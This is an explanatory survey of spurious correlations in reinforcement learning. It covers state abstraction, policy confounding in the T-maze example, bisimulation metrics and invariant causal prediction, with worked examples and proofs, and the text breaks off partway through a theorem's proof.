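# Spurious correlations between observations and rewards in reinforcement learning, and the role of state abstraction

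## Observations, rewards, state abstraction and causal dependence

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that chooses actions, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward is only a number and doesn't identify what caused it, so the agent can come to rely on a feature of its input that merely accompanied reward in training. This is called a spurious correlation, and the agent's behaviour fails when the feature no longer accompanies reward. State abstraction, which merges situations that seem equivalent for the task, can remove such features or make them part of the agent's representation of its situation.

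In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) imagine an office robot that fetches coffee and makes copies. It can reach the coffee machine by a direct corridor or by a longer route through the printer room, which it learns to avoid. During training, it therefore comes to enter the printer room only when someone has ordered copies. Later, someone orders coffee while the corridor is blocked, so the robot takes the longer route. It returns with a photocopy because it has learned to treat being in the printer room as a sign that copies are wanted. Nothing in the office was new to the robot, as a wet floor or a request for a glass of water would have been, since the longer route had always been open.

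### The decision problem

The usual model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $T(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and usually a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. For the robot, a state would have to include its location, what it is carrying and the current order.

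An observation is what the agent receives at one time step. It may lack information the task needs or include information the task doesn't need. If the robot hears the order only once, at the start, its later camera images don't contain the order. They do show the pattern of the carpet, which is a distractor, meaning a feature that affects neither the reward nor anything leading to it. When single observations lack needed information, the agent can use the whole history of observations and actions, which restores the Markov property.

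A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of rewards, $G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, and a value function gives the expected return. The value function $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on, and $Q^{\star}$ is the same quantity under the best possible policy. On-policy methods learn only from data that the current policy has collected. Off-policy methods can also use data from other policies, typically the agent's own past experience stored in a replay buffer.

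### What an abstraction preserves

A state abstraction is a function $\phi$ from the states of a problem to a smaller set. If $\phi(s_1) = \phi(s_2)$, the agent treats the two states as one. In deep reinforcement learning, the abstraction comes from an encoder in the agent's neural network rather than being written by hand. The encoder turns observations into an internal representation and merges states by ignoring some of the differences between them.

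Fewer states mean less to learn. *Off-policy Evaluation with Deeply-abstracted States* (2024) adds a further attraction: when researchers estimate how well one policy would do from data that another policy gathered, *Off-policy Evaluation with Deeply-abstracted States* (2024) argues that merging states can reduce the mismatch between the two. The price is that merging usually destroys the Markov property, as Congeduti and Oliehoek (2022), in *A Cross-Field Review of State Abstraction for Markov Decision Processes*, explain. What happens next now depends on which of the merged states the agent is really in, and its past holds clues about that. The merged problem is again an MDP, with nothing lost, if any two merged states $s_1$ and $s_2$ satisfy, for every action $a$ and every merged group $\bar{s}'$,

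$$R(s_1,a) = R(s_2,a) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{s' \in \bar{s}'} T(s' \mid s_1,a) = \sum_{s' \in \bar{s}'} T(s' \mid s_2,a).$$

In words, states in the same group must have the same reward and the same chance of landing in each group. An abstraction that meets these conditions is a Markov representation, also called a "bisimulation" or "model-irrelevance abstraction". Real problems contain few pairs of states that match so exactly, and Congeduti and Oliehoek note that requiring an exact match shrinks the problem very little. Most practical abstractions preserve less of the original problem's rewards and transitions.

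*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) classifies state abstractions by how much information they preserve. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) summarises the classification in five levels. An abstraction may preserve the whole model (rewards and transitions), the values of every policy, the optimal values, the optimal action together with its value, or the optimal action alone. An example with four rooms is enough to distinguish most of these levels. In each room the agent can go left or right, and there is no discounting.

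| Room | Going left | Going right | Optimal value of left, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reward 1, episode ends | reward 0, episode ends | 1, 0 |
| 2 | reward 0, leads to room 1 | reward 0, episode ends | 1, 0 |
| 3 | reward 1, episode ends | reward 0.5, episode ends | 1, 0.5 |
| 4 | reward 5, episode ends | reward 0, episode ends | 5, 0 |

An abstraction that preserves the whole model keeps all four rooms separate and can merge only duplicates, such as room 1 with red wallpaper and room 1 with blue. One that preserves the values of every policy also keeps all four separate, because under a policy that goes right in room 1, going left is worth 0 in room 2 but still 1 in room 1. One that preserves only optimal values can merge rooms 1 and 2. One that preserves only the best action and its value can also merge room 3 with them, because the half point for going right in room 3 no longer matters.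 One that preserves only the best action can merge all four.

Walsh and colleagues report that planning with an abstraction like that last merger can yield a policy that is suboptimal in the original problem, whereas planning at the four finer levels is safe. This can happen here even though going left is best in every room. Suppose there is a corridor in front of the rooms, where going right leads to room 4, worth 5, and going left earns 3 and ends the episode. The agent should go right. But a planner that has merged the rooms assigns them all a single value, which is about 2.3 if it weights the four equally, so it goes left.

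*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) seems to contradict this, because it contains a guarantee that merging states with the same optimal action yields a policy that is exactly optimal in the original problem. But the construction starts from an optimal policy that has already been computed. Here that policy is "right in the corridor, left in any room", which can be expressed in the merged states. An agent that still has to find that policy from merged data has no such guarantee. Its estimates depend on how much weight each hidden room gets, and those weights come from how often the agent happened to visit each room in training.

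Which level do actual systems reach? Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, sorted some twenty methods by this criterion. Ordinary model-free methods, which train the encoder only through the value function, preserve optimal values at best. Many newer methods also train the encoder to predict its own next output, and these can preserve the whole model. Self-prediction would be useless by itself, because an encoder that always outputs the same constant predicts its next output perfectly. Combined with correct optimal values it is enough, even if the network never learns to predict rewards as such, because the expected reward follows by subtraction:

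$$R(z,a) = Q^{\star}(z,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q^{\star}(z',a')\big],$$

where $z$ is the encoder's current output and $z'$ its next one. These are statements about the encoder that belongs to a perfectly learned value function, and a real training run may stop well short of that.

Every level forbids merging states that differ in the protected quantity, but none requires merging states that agree in it, so a function that merges nothing satisfies them all. This matters for spurious correlations because a representation proven to preserve the whole model may still carry the wallpaper. Excluding the wallpaper also requires minimality. For states made up of separate variables, Suau and colleagues call a representation minimal if dropping any further variable would stop it being Markov. They add that computing Markov representations is typically intractable.

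### Causes and correlations

In a causal graph, each variable is a node and each direct influence is an arrow. If one variable has arrows to two others, it is their common cause, or confounder, and the two tend to be correlated even if neither affects the other. The path that links them through the common cause is called a backdoor path because it starts with an arrow pointing into one of the variables. The do-operator, which Judea Pearl introduced, represents an intervention that closes this path. Writing $\mathrm{do}(X = x)$ means setting $X$ to $x$ from outside, which deletes all arrows into $X$ and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged.

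da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of doctors who give aggressive treatment mainly to patients they sense to be gravely ill. Some invented figures show how far this can mislead. Let half of all patients be gravely ill, and let doctors treat 90% of these aggressively but only 10% of the others. Let the treatment raise the chance of recovery from 30% to 50% for the gravely ill and from 90% to 95% for the rest. It helps everyone. In the hospital's records, though, 54.5% of treated patients recover and 84% of untreated ones. Had the hospital assigned treatment by lot, the figures would be 72.5% and 60%. With $a$ for the treatment, $r$ for recovery and $u$ for how ill the patient is,

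$$P(r \mid a) = \sum_u P(r \mid a,u)\,P(u \mid a), \qquad P(r \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = \sum_u P(r \mid a,u)\,P(u).$$

The sums differ only in their weights, because a treatment is evidence about who the patient is when it is observed but not when it is imposed. If the hospital has recorded $u$, we can calculate the second sum from the records without running an experiment, using the backdoor adjustment. We can't do this if the doctor sensed $u$ intuitively and nobody recorded it.

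The same comparison works for a feature of an observation. The dependence of reward on a feature is spurious if

$$P(\text{reward} \mid \text{feature}) \neq P(\text{reward} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{feature})),$$

where the left-hand side is the frequency in the training data. Suppose half of the robot's orders are for copies. Whenever the trained robot is in the printer room, making copies earns the reward. Place the robot there regardless of the order, and making copies earns it half the time. The order is the common cause: it sends the robot to one room or the other by way of the policy, and it also fixes which errand counts.

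A feature can still affect the reward when this inequality holds. Aggressive treatment in the example does help, but the observed dependence gets both the size and the direction of its effect wrong. Ruling out a feature also requires testing its effect on the return, since it may affect only later rewards. In pole balancing, a standard exercise, the agent pushes a cart back and forth to keep a hinged pole upright and earns 1 for every step the pole stays up. Intervening on the pole's velocity would leave the reward at the current step unchanged, but velocity affects whether the pole is still up a second later. A causal feature is therefore one that affects the reward now or later through the dynamics. The requirements for a Markov representation already cover these delayed effects. An encoder that had to predict only the current reward could discard velocity, but one that must also predict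 its own next output has to keep it, because the next angle depends on it.

### Five sources of spurious correlation

- A hidden common cause: doctors reserve a treatment for the sickest patients, so in the records it goes with poor outcomes.
- A regularity of the training levels: a self-driving car that has trained only in sunny California links blue sky with safety, an example from da Costa Cunha and colleagues.
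- The agent's own policy: the robot goes to the printer room only for copies. Suau and colleagues call this policy confounding.
- Too little data: in the few episodes the agent has seen, the winning door happened to be the red one.
- A display that reports the reward: the score on a game screen rises when the agent earns points, but painting a higher number there would earn none.

The last case doesn't require a common cause. The reward affects the display directly, and intervening on the display removes that effect.

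When observations contain many features, some can match the outcome by chance. A feature that is pure coin-flipping will match the outcome in at least 15 of 20 episodes about 2% of the time, so out of a hundred such features, two will do so on average. Suau and colleagues cite work by Amy Zhang and co-authors in which agents trained on a small set of trajectories failed on others from the same simulator. Training on more episodes fixes this problem but not the other four sources of spurious correlation. A million sunny drives, for example, only make the link between blue sky and safety look firmer. Testing on held-out episodes doesn't help with those sources either, because the held-out episodes contain the same regularity. Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, notes more generally that cross-validation, the standard check of this kind, cannot show how a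 model will perform under a change that its developers did not foresee and include in the evaluation. Exposing these correlations requires varying something that training held constant. Invariant causal prediction, for example, compares several environments to find the features whose relation to the target is the same in all of them.

### Keeping a proxy, dropping a cause

Abstraction can go wrong by keeping a proxy, a feature that predicts reward only because it is correlated with a causal one. Suau and colleagues describe a grid world in which the agent observes its location and the current time step, always starts from the same cell, and has to reach a goal while avoiding penalty cells. Once the agent follows one fixed route, each time step corresponds to exactly one cell. It can then predict every reward and transition on that route, and choose every move, from the time step alone. Yet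 time has no role in the task, because the goal and the penalty cells stay where they are. If such an agent is delayed by a single step, every later move is meant for a cell it has not yet reached.

In the printer room, the robot makes a different kind of mistake by ignoring the order, which is a causal feature. It could do so without performing worse as long as its location revealed what the order was. The robot needs its location for either errand, so a minimal representation of the task would contain both the location and the order. The two kinds of mistake can occur together, as in the agent that relies on the clock and has also stopped using its location. Suau and colleagues, following Andrew McCallum, regard abstraction and the confusion of states that should stay distinct as two aspects of the same thing.

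Keeping a proxy and dropping a cause are still worth distinguishing, because different tests reveal them and they need opposite repairs. Changing only the proxy reveals the first fault if the agent's behaviour shifts when it should not, and changing only the cause reveals the second if behaviour stays the same when it should shift. More abstraction can repair the first fault if it removes the proxy, but it can only make the second worse, because the representation already holds too little information. For example, removing every clock and all the wallpaper from the robot's input would not stop it from bringing back a photocopy from the printer room.

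## Theory of correlations that the agent's own policy creates

The office robot created the link between the printer room and orders for copies by settling on its routes. *Bad Habits* (Suau et al., posted in 2023 and published in 2024) explains mathematically how this happens. Its main example is a maze small enough to work through by hand.

### The T-maze

At the start of each episode, the agent sees a green or purple signal. It then travels to the far end of the maze, where there is a green goal and a purple goal. Each step gives a reward of −0.1. The agent sees its location at every step. It sees the signal only at the start but can remember it. An episode can end in four ways.

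| Signal | Goal reached | Goal reward | Happens under the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| green | green | +1 | yes |
| purple | purple | +1 | yes |
| green | purple | −1 | no |
| purple | green | −1 | no |

A trained agent goes up and follows the top path when it sees green, and goes down and follows the bottom path when it sees purple. From the second step onward, being on the top path means the signal was green. The agent can therefore forget the signal and follow whichever path it is on without losing reward. This works only if the two routes don't overlap. The maze has other routes that are just as short, and if the agent uses two that share a cell, its location there doesn't reveal the signal. Two agents with the same score can therefore differ in whether they still need the signal.

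Now suppose that something pushes the agent onto the other path with probability $p$. An agent that relies only on location then walks to the wrong goal with probability $p$, so its expected goal reward is

$$(1-p)(+1) + p(-1) = 1 - 2p.$$

This calculation is not in *Bad Habits*. At $p = 1/2$ the agent earns 0, no more than by picking a goal at random, and if it always slips it earns −1. An agent that remembers the signal still earns 1, minus 0.1 for each extra step it needs to cross back. The formula also shows that forgetting may reduce reward only slightly during training. If the agent slips in one training episode out of a hundred, remembering the signal adds at most 0.02 per episode, a fifth of the penalty for a single step.

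### Representations relative to a policy

Suau and colleagues treat a state as a list of variables, or factors. In the T-maze, the list is the whole history of locations, signal readings and actions, because the current observation alone doesn't contain the signal. A representation $\phi$ keeps some of the variables, possibly different ones in different states, and merges states that agree on everything it keeps. The initial signal and the current location form a Markov representation, since they determine the reward and the next location for every action. This representation is also minimal, because dropping either variable would make it non-Markov. Suau and colleagues call a variable superfluous if it appears in no minimal representation. The agent's third action is an example.

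The Markov conditions apply even to states that a trained agent never enters. To relax them, let $\mathcal{S}^{\pi}$ be the set of states that a policy $\pi$ visits. The representation is $\pi$-Markov if, for all $s_t$ and $s_{t+1}$ in $\mathcal{S}^{\pi}$ and every action $a_t$ that $\pi$ sometimes takes in $s_t$,

$$R(s_t,a_t) = R^{\pi}(\phi(s_t),a_t) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s_t,a_t) = P^{\pi}(\phi(s_{t+1}) \mid \phi(s_t),a_t).$$

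Here $R^{\pi}(\phi(s_t),a_t)$ is the reward in any visited state that $\phi$ merges with $s_t$, and the sum runs over the visited states that $\phi$ merges with $s_{t+1}$.

If the agent's policy is to always stand still, it never leaves the first cell and gets the same reward at every step, so a representation that keeps no variables is $\pi$-Markov. That policy is a bad one, but good policies can also allow the agent to drop variables from a minimal representation. Under the optimal policy in the T-maze, the agent needs the signal at the start to choose a path, but from the second step onward it can keep only its location.

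### The definition of policy confounding

Suau and colleagues draw two causal graphs of the maze. In the first, the agent acts at random, so the signal does not influence where the agent goes, and predicting the reward at the eighth step requires both the signal and the location. In the second, the agent follows the optimal policy, so the signal determines the first action, which affects every later location. This opens a backdoor path from the location through the first action to the signal, and on to the reward. Suau and colleagues call the policy the confounder. In more usual terminology, the confounder would be the hidden choice of goal that the signal indicates, and the policy would connect that choice to the location.

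Write $z$ for what a representation $\phi$ keeps of the current state and $z'$ for what it keeps of the next one. In their definition, a policy $\pi$ confounds $\phi$ if at least one of two inequalities holds for some $z$, $z'$ and action $a$. The first concerns the reward:

$$R^{\pi}(z,a) \neq R^{\pi}(\mathrm{do}(z),a).$$

The second concerns the transitions:

$$P^{\pi}(z' \mid z,a) \neq P^{\pi}(z' \mid \mathrm{do}(z),a).$$

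The T-maze satisfies the reward inequality when the representation is the agent's location. Under the optimal policy, arriving at the green goal always earns 1. If we place the agent there regardless of the signal, it earns 1 or −1. The transition inequality doesn't hold, because movement in the maze works the same way after either signal.

This reverses if we replace the goals with two doors, each of which opens only if the signal had its colour, and put the reward in a room behind them. Under the optimal policy, pushing at the green door always gets the agent into the room. If we instead place the agent at that door, it gets through only if the signal was green. The push gives a reward of −0.1 whether or not the door opens, so the immediate reward shows no difference, and only the transition inequality detects the problem.

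A related kind of confounding can arise when an algorithm trains on short segments of longer episodes. *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that events before a segment can affect both the actions in it and the rewards that follow. Unlike the T-maze agent, which has access to the signal but does not need to remember it, this learner never receives the missing history. The paper compares this set-up with an aligned one, in which the policy that collects the data uses no more history than the learner can.

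### What the theorems establish

*Bad Habits* shows in Proposition 1 that, for any policy and any minimal representation, there is a $\pi$-Markov representation that needs no more variables and in some cases needs fewer. It never needs more because conditions that hold in every state also hold in the states the policy visits, and the T-maze is an example where it needs fewer. A supporting lemma shows that if, in every state two policies both visit, the first takes only actions that the second also takes, then the first needs no more variables than the second. Training usually narrows a policy in this way, from trying everything to repeating one route, so an agent may need fewer variables as its performance improves.

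Theorem 1 concerns a $\pi$-Markov representation that keeps only some of the variables in a minimal one. It states that the policy confounds any such representation. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that the policy does not confound the representation. Then the observed and intervened quantities are equal for every state and action.
2. The intervention covers every state in a merged group, including those the policy never visits. Equality therefore means that all the states in a group have the same reward and the same probability of leading to each other group.
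3. These are exactly the conditions for a Markov representation.
4. But a representation that keeps only some of a minimal representation's variables can't be Markov, by the definition of minimal.

The second step makes "not confounded" mean almost the same thing as "Markov", so the theorem nearly follows from the definition. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) goes on to call Markov representations "causal state representations". A representation that is accurate along the policy's own paths, but not everywhere, must fail somewhere off those paths or for some action that the policy doesn't take.

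Some of these failures may not deserve to be called confounding. In rooms 1 and 3 of the earlier table, going left earns 1, while going right earns 0 in room 1 and 0.5 in room 3. Suppose that each episode starts in one of these rooms at random and that the policy always goes left. A representation that ignores the room is $\pi$-Markov, but a minimal representation has to keep the room. By Theorem 1, the policy therefore confounds the smaller representation. But the agent visits both rooms equally often, and its policy has not created any correlation. The smaller representation only lacks information about going right, which the agent never does.

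The problem is in the second step of the proof, which assumes that the observed reward for each action is a single number. In these rooms, the observed reward for going right is two numbers, and the intervention produces the same two. Whether the theorem holds here depends on how we interpret an equation with two values on each side. The problem doesn't arise in the T-maze, because the signal affects the outcome of an action that the policy does take.

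Proposition 2 covers the opposite mistake. A representation can be minimal for a policy, meaning that dropping any variable would stop it being $\pi$-Markov, and still contain a superfluous variable. The example is the grid world with a clock from the previous section, which Suau and colleagues call "Watch the Time". The clock can replace location there only if both the environment and the policy are deterministic, since any randomness in the moves would put the agent in different cells at the same time step. Even then, location predicts just as well as the clock on a route that never crosses itself, so the training data give no reason to prefer either.

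Theorem 1 as stated doesn't apply to the clock, because the clock is not one of the variables in the minimal representation. The same proof still works, though, since the clock alone is $\pi$-Markov but not Markov. If an agent's representation keeps both its location and the time, the representation is Markov, so it isn't confounded under the definition. But the part of the network that chooses actions can still use only the clock, in which case the agent will fail after a delay, as before. The definition misses this failure because it depends only on what information the representation keeps, not on how the agent uses it.

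### What the intervention means

*Reconciling Causality and Statistics* (2020) explains that an intervention in Pearl's sense produces a new probability distribution. In the T-maze, an intervention would place the agent at the green goal without changing the signal. If the two signals are equally common, the reward is 1 in half of the episodes and −1 in the other half, so the average is 0. We need to know how the maze works to calculate this, because the trained agent's records contain no episode in which it reached the green goal after a purple signal.

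Suau and colleagues use the do-operator differently. For them, $\mathrm{do}(z)$ means considering every state that $\phi$ maps to $z$, whether or not the policy visits it. They give the result for the green goal as "±1", which lists the possible rewards without their probabilities, so the reward inequality compares a number with a set.

Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2015) define a similar operator in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, which studies how to find high-level causes in detailed measurements, such as which features of an image make neurons fire. To intervene on a high-level variable, they set the detailed state to any member of the corresponding group, and they also decline to specify a distribution over interventions. But all members of a group have the same effect by construction, so it doesn't matter which one we pick. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) describes what goes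 wrong without this condition. We can raise the average of two quantities by raising either one, so if the two have different effects, raising the average has no definite effect.

The groups in *Bad Habits* don't have to satisfy that condition, and when they don't, the result is "±1". On this reading, the definition tests whether an intervention on the representation has a definite outcome. That is a reasonable requirement for a representation, but it is broader than the usual meaning of confounding, which is why the two rooms can fall under Theorem 1.

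Whether we find confounding depends on the probabilities we supply. Let $q$ be the probability that the signal was green when we place the agent at the green goal. The expected reward is then $2q - 1$. Pearl's operator gives $q = 1/2$ and a reward of 0, which differs from the observed reward of 1. If we instead weight the states by how often the trained agent visits them, then $q = 1$, the two rewards are equal and the confounding disappears.

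Suau uses weights of this second kind in *Breaking Habits* to define the value of a merged group:

$$P^{\pi}(s' \mid \phi(s)) = \frac{d^{\pi}(s')}{\sum_{s'' \in \text{group}} d^{\pi}(s'')},$$

where $d^{\pi}(s')$ is the share of time that the policy spends in state $s'$. These weights suit his purpose, which is to describe what an agent learns from its own experience, and he keeps the unweighted operator in his definition of confounding. They could not be used there, because they preserve the very correlation that the intervention is supposed to break. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) makes a similar point about interventions on aggregate variables. The intervention has to disconnect every component from its usual causes, and anything weaker risks mistaking confounding for a causal effect.

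Weighting states by their probability would make the definition a matter of degree. In the original version, a single state that differs from the others in its merged group is enough for confounding, however unlikely that state is. With weights, a rare state has little influence, but differences can cancel out. Suppose a group contains three equally weighted states, one visited with a reward of 1 and two unvisited with rewards of 0 and 2. The average reward under intervention is then 1, exactly as observed. The second step in the proof of Theorem 1 therefore fails, since equality no longer shows that every state in the group has the same reward. Comparing full reward distributions would fix this example, but differences in transition probabilities can also cancel out. For example, a probability of 0.5 in the visited state can match an average of 0.2 and 0.8 in the unvisited ones.

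### Similarity measures tied to a policy

Since few states match exactly, many methods measure how similar two states are instead. The standard measure is the bisimulation metric, which puts two states close together if every action earns similar rewards in both and leads to states that are themselves close:

$$d(s,t) = \max_a \Big( |R(s,a) - R(t,a)| + \gamma\, W_d\big(T(\cdot \mid s,a),\, T(\cdot \mid t,a)\big) \Big).$$

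The term $W_d$ is the Wasserstein distance, the lowest cost of turning one distribution over next states into the other. Castro (2019), in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, objects that this metric is too pessimistic. One terrible action that no sensible agent would take can put two states far apart even if they have the same optimal value. His alternative compares only what happens under a particular policy:

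$$d^{\pi}(s,t) = |R^{\pi}_s - R^{\pi}_t| + \gamma\, W_{d^{\pi}}\big(P^{\pi}_s,\, P^{\pi}_t\big),$$

where $R^{\pi}_s$ is the average reward and $P^{\pi}_s$ the distribution over next states when the agent follows $\pi$ from $s$. Castro proves that $|V^{\pi}(s) - V^{\pi}(t)| \le d^{\pi}(s,t)$, where $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return from $s$ under $\pi$. States that are close under this metric therefore have similar values, but only for that policy.

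Actions that the policy never takes have no effect on the distance. Under the policy that always goes left, rooms 1 and 3 are at distance zero, and would remain so if going right in room 3 earned 5, even though the agent should then go right in that room. The problem is worse in the T-maze. The optimal policy collects the same sequence of rewards whether it starts from a green signal or a purple one, because the two paths are equally long. The two starting states are therefore at distance zero, and an encoder that merged them would lose the signal at the only moment the agent can see it.

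Suau and colleagues describe Castro's metric as similar to their $\pi$-Markov representations and argue that grouping states this way can cause failures when the agent leaves its usual path. A $\pi$-Markov representation, however, has to match rewards and transitions separately for each action the policy takes, but only in visited states, whereas Castro's metric averages over actions and compares all states. If computed exactly for the whole T-maze, the metric would distinguish being next to the green goal after a green signal from being there after a purple one, because the policy earns different returns from the two. An estimate based only on the policy's own trajectories can't make that distinction, since the second situation never occurs in them. Castro's neural-network estimates for Atari games used data that trained agents had collected in ordinary play.

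Agarwal, Machado and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar problem in a task where the agent moves right and must jump at a particular distance from an obstacle. When computed for the optimal policy, Castro's metric merges states that are equally far from the start, even when the obstacles are in different places and the agent should jump at different times. This is much like relying on a clock. Their alternative compares the policy's actions instead of its rewards. In the T-maze, this would separate the two starting states because the agent goes up from one and down from the other.

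They trained agents on 18 layouts and tested them on the other 268, using random image changes during training to help the agents generalize. In the main split, with results averaged over 100 runs, agents solved 50.7% of the test layouts with the image changes alone. Adding Castro's metric lowered this to 41.4%, and adding the action-based metric together with a new embedding method raised it to 87%. The embedding method, which is how a network learns to reflect the distances, made a large difference:

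| Metric | Older embedding method | New embedding method |
|---|---|---|
| Castro's metric | 41.4% | 23.1% |
| Action-based metric | 17.5% | 87.0% |

With the older method, the action-based metric did worse than Castro's, so the metric alone doesn't explain the improvement. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the new method makes the network follow the metric more closely, which would help if the metric merges the right states and hurt if it merges the wrong ones. In all four cases the metric was relative to the optimal policy, so the experiment doesn't show how well the full bisimulation metric would have done with the same networks.

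The case for policy-relative metrics rests largely on how much computation the full metric requires. Castro reports that the time needed to compute the full metric grows with the fourth power of the number of states, and the computation requires a complete list of them. *Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), which Suau and colleagues cite on the difficulty of finding Markov representations, notes that the exact bisimulation groups can be computed in time polynomial in the number of states, but thirty on/off variables already produce about a billion states. *Stable Offline Value Function Learning with Bisimulation-based Representations* (2024) adds that exact bisimulation is hard to satisfy statistically as well as computationally.

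Fixing a policy removes the maximum over actions from the metric. If the environment and the policy are both deterministic, the distance between two states depends only on their rewards and the distance between their next states, so a network can learn it from samples. Part of this gain comes from determinism, since Castro's sampling method also works for the full metric. It then needs samples in which the agent took the same action in both states, and these samples must cover every action.

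Castro also argues that many algorithms deal only with the current policy, which they improve as they go. The metric can be updated along with the policy. This works less well if a better policy would have to treat the merged states differently, as in the version of room 3 where going right earns 5.

Researchers still use these metrics, usually by training an encoder so that the distance between its outputs for two states matches $d^{\pi}$ (*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, 2026). In *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that the conventional metric fails to represent certain distinct situations. They attribute this to an imprecise definition of the reward difference and propose a measure over state-action pairs instead.

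### Lookup tables and neural networks

An agent that stores its values in a lookup table has a separate entry for every state. In the T-maze, one entry covers being on the top path after a purple signal. The agent can fill it in while still exploring, and later training on the usual paths leaves it unchanged. If the agent later slips into this state, it looks up the entry and crosses back. The table has to include the signal, since a table of locations alone would merge states that differ only in the signal. The agent must also have visited the state often enough to learn what to do there. Suau and colleagues note that some tabular methods also merge states, but that they normally do so before the agent learns a policy, so the policy can't influence what gets merged.

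A neural network uses the same weights for many states. A model with just two weights shows why this matters. Let $l$ be 1 on the top path and −1 on the bottom path, and let $x$ be 1 for a green signal and −1 for a purple one. Suppose that the agent heads for the green goal if

$$a\,l + b\,x > 0$$

and for the purple goal otherwise. On the usual paths $l = x$, so the agent always chooses correctly as long as $a + b$ is positive. After a slip $l = -x$, and it chooses correctly only if $b$ is greater than $a$. Data from the usual paths contain no information about which of the two is larger.

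The agent doesn't necessarily forget the signal. In the two-weight model, ordinary gradient descent on the usual paths changes $a$ and $b$ by the same amount, so an agent that learned the right difference while exploring would keep it. In deep networks, however, updates for one set of states can overwrite what the network learned about others. Suau and colleagues think the danger is greatest once an agent has committed to a policy and keeps training on the same trajectories. They also suspect that confounding can occur early in training, if the agent learns too much from one fixed policy and forms a representation that is hard to correct later.

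Their propositions show only that a smaller representation would be sufficient under the policy. Whether a network learns one depends on the training algorithm and the data. In their T-maze experiments, an agent that trained only on data from its current policy did stop using the signal.

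## Theory of correlations that come from the environment

The T-maze agent could have broken its spurious correlation by crossing to the other path, but some correlations hold wherever the agent goes. A car that trains only in sunny California sees a blue sky however it drives, so no change of policy would reveal that the sky doesn't matter. The theory of such correlations mostly concerns what extra information the agent needs and how much of it.

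### What one environment cannot reveal

Suppose that a state consists of two binary variables, $s$ and $w$. One action earns a reward of 1 when $s = 1$, and the other earns 1 when $s = 0$. The variable $w$ is a distractor, such as the colour of a wall. In the training environment, $w = s$ at every step, whatever the agent does, so the agent only sees the states $(s, w) = (0,0)$ and $(1,1)$.

An encoder that reads only $s$ and one that reads only $w$ merge different states across all four combinations. The first merges (0,0) with (0,1), and the second merges (0,0) with (1,0). But the data contain only (0,0) and (1,1), and both encoders separate these two, so their partitions of the observed states are identical. Any criterion that depends only on which observed states an abstraction merges, and on the rewards, transitions or values of those states, must therefore give both encoders the same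 result. Minimality doesn't distinguish them, because each keeps one variable, and more data doesn't help, because every new sample is again (0,0) or (1,1). Yet if someone repaints the walls at random, an agent that reads $s$ still earns 1 per choice, while an agent that reads $w$ earns 0.5 on average.

Lyle states the general conclusion that one environment is not usually enough to identify spurious variables, but this two-variable argument is not hers. The argument covers only what can be determined from the data. A network's architecture or training procedure may still make it more likely to learn one of the encoders, but that could just as easily be the wrong one, for example because a large coloured wall is easier to detect than a small object.

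Even an imperfect match between $w$ and $s$ can cause trouble. Suppose $w$ differs from $s$ in 1% of steps. If the agent sees $s$ exactly, with enough data it will learn that $w$ adds nothing. But if it measures $s$ with a sensor that is right only 90% of the time, the wall indicates $s$ more accurately than the sensor does in this environment, and an agent that fits its training data well will rely on the wall.

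### Block MDPs and the ancestors of the reward

*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) supplies the missing information by training in several environments. A block MDP is a decision process with hidden states in which each observation can come from only one state, though one state can produce many observations, as when the same kitchen has different wallpaper. The environments in a family share their hidden states, transitions and rewards, but differ in the function $q_e$ that produces an observation $x = q_e(s,\eta)$ from the hidden state $s$ and noise $\eta$.

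A single camera image of the office robot's printer room breaks this rule because it fits either order. The robot's whole history would satisfy the rule. Zhang and colleagues derive a lower bound on the error of any shared abstraction when environments produce the same observation from states with different values.

In the basic version, the noise is new at every step. The relaxed version allows the noise to have its own dynamics, which can differ between environments:

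$$P_e(s',\eta' \mid s,\eta,a) = p(s' \mid s,a)\; p_e(\eta' \mid s,\eta).$$

The hidden state can influence the noise, but the noise never influences the hidden state or the reward. This allows strong spurious correlations. For instance, the noise could be a copy of the previous hidden state.

The main theorem applies when observations consist of separate variables and two further assumptions hold. First, the next values of any two variables must be independent given the current observation. Lyle gives an example that violates this assumption, in which the same coin flip sets two variables at each step, so they always move together even though the process is Markov. Second, each environment must result from an intervention on a single variable. An appendix adds that this variable must not be a causal ancestor of the reward, meaning a variable from which a chain of arrows leads to the reward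 over any number of steps. Intervening on such a variable would change the dynamics that all the environments are supposed to share.

Under these assumptions, Theorem 1 states that keeping exactly the ancestors of the reward gives a Markov representation in every environment of the family. The direct causes alone are not enough: the pole's velocity in pole balancing affects only later rewards, but it is still an ancestor. The proof has three steps:

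1. The reward depends only on its direct causes, which are all ancestors. States that agree on the ancestors therefore have the same reward.
2. Every cause of an ancestor is itself an ancestor. The next values of the ancestors therefore depend only on their current values and the action.
3. The remaining variables may behave differently in each environment, but the probabilities of their next values always add up to 1, so they drop out of the sum over merged states.

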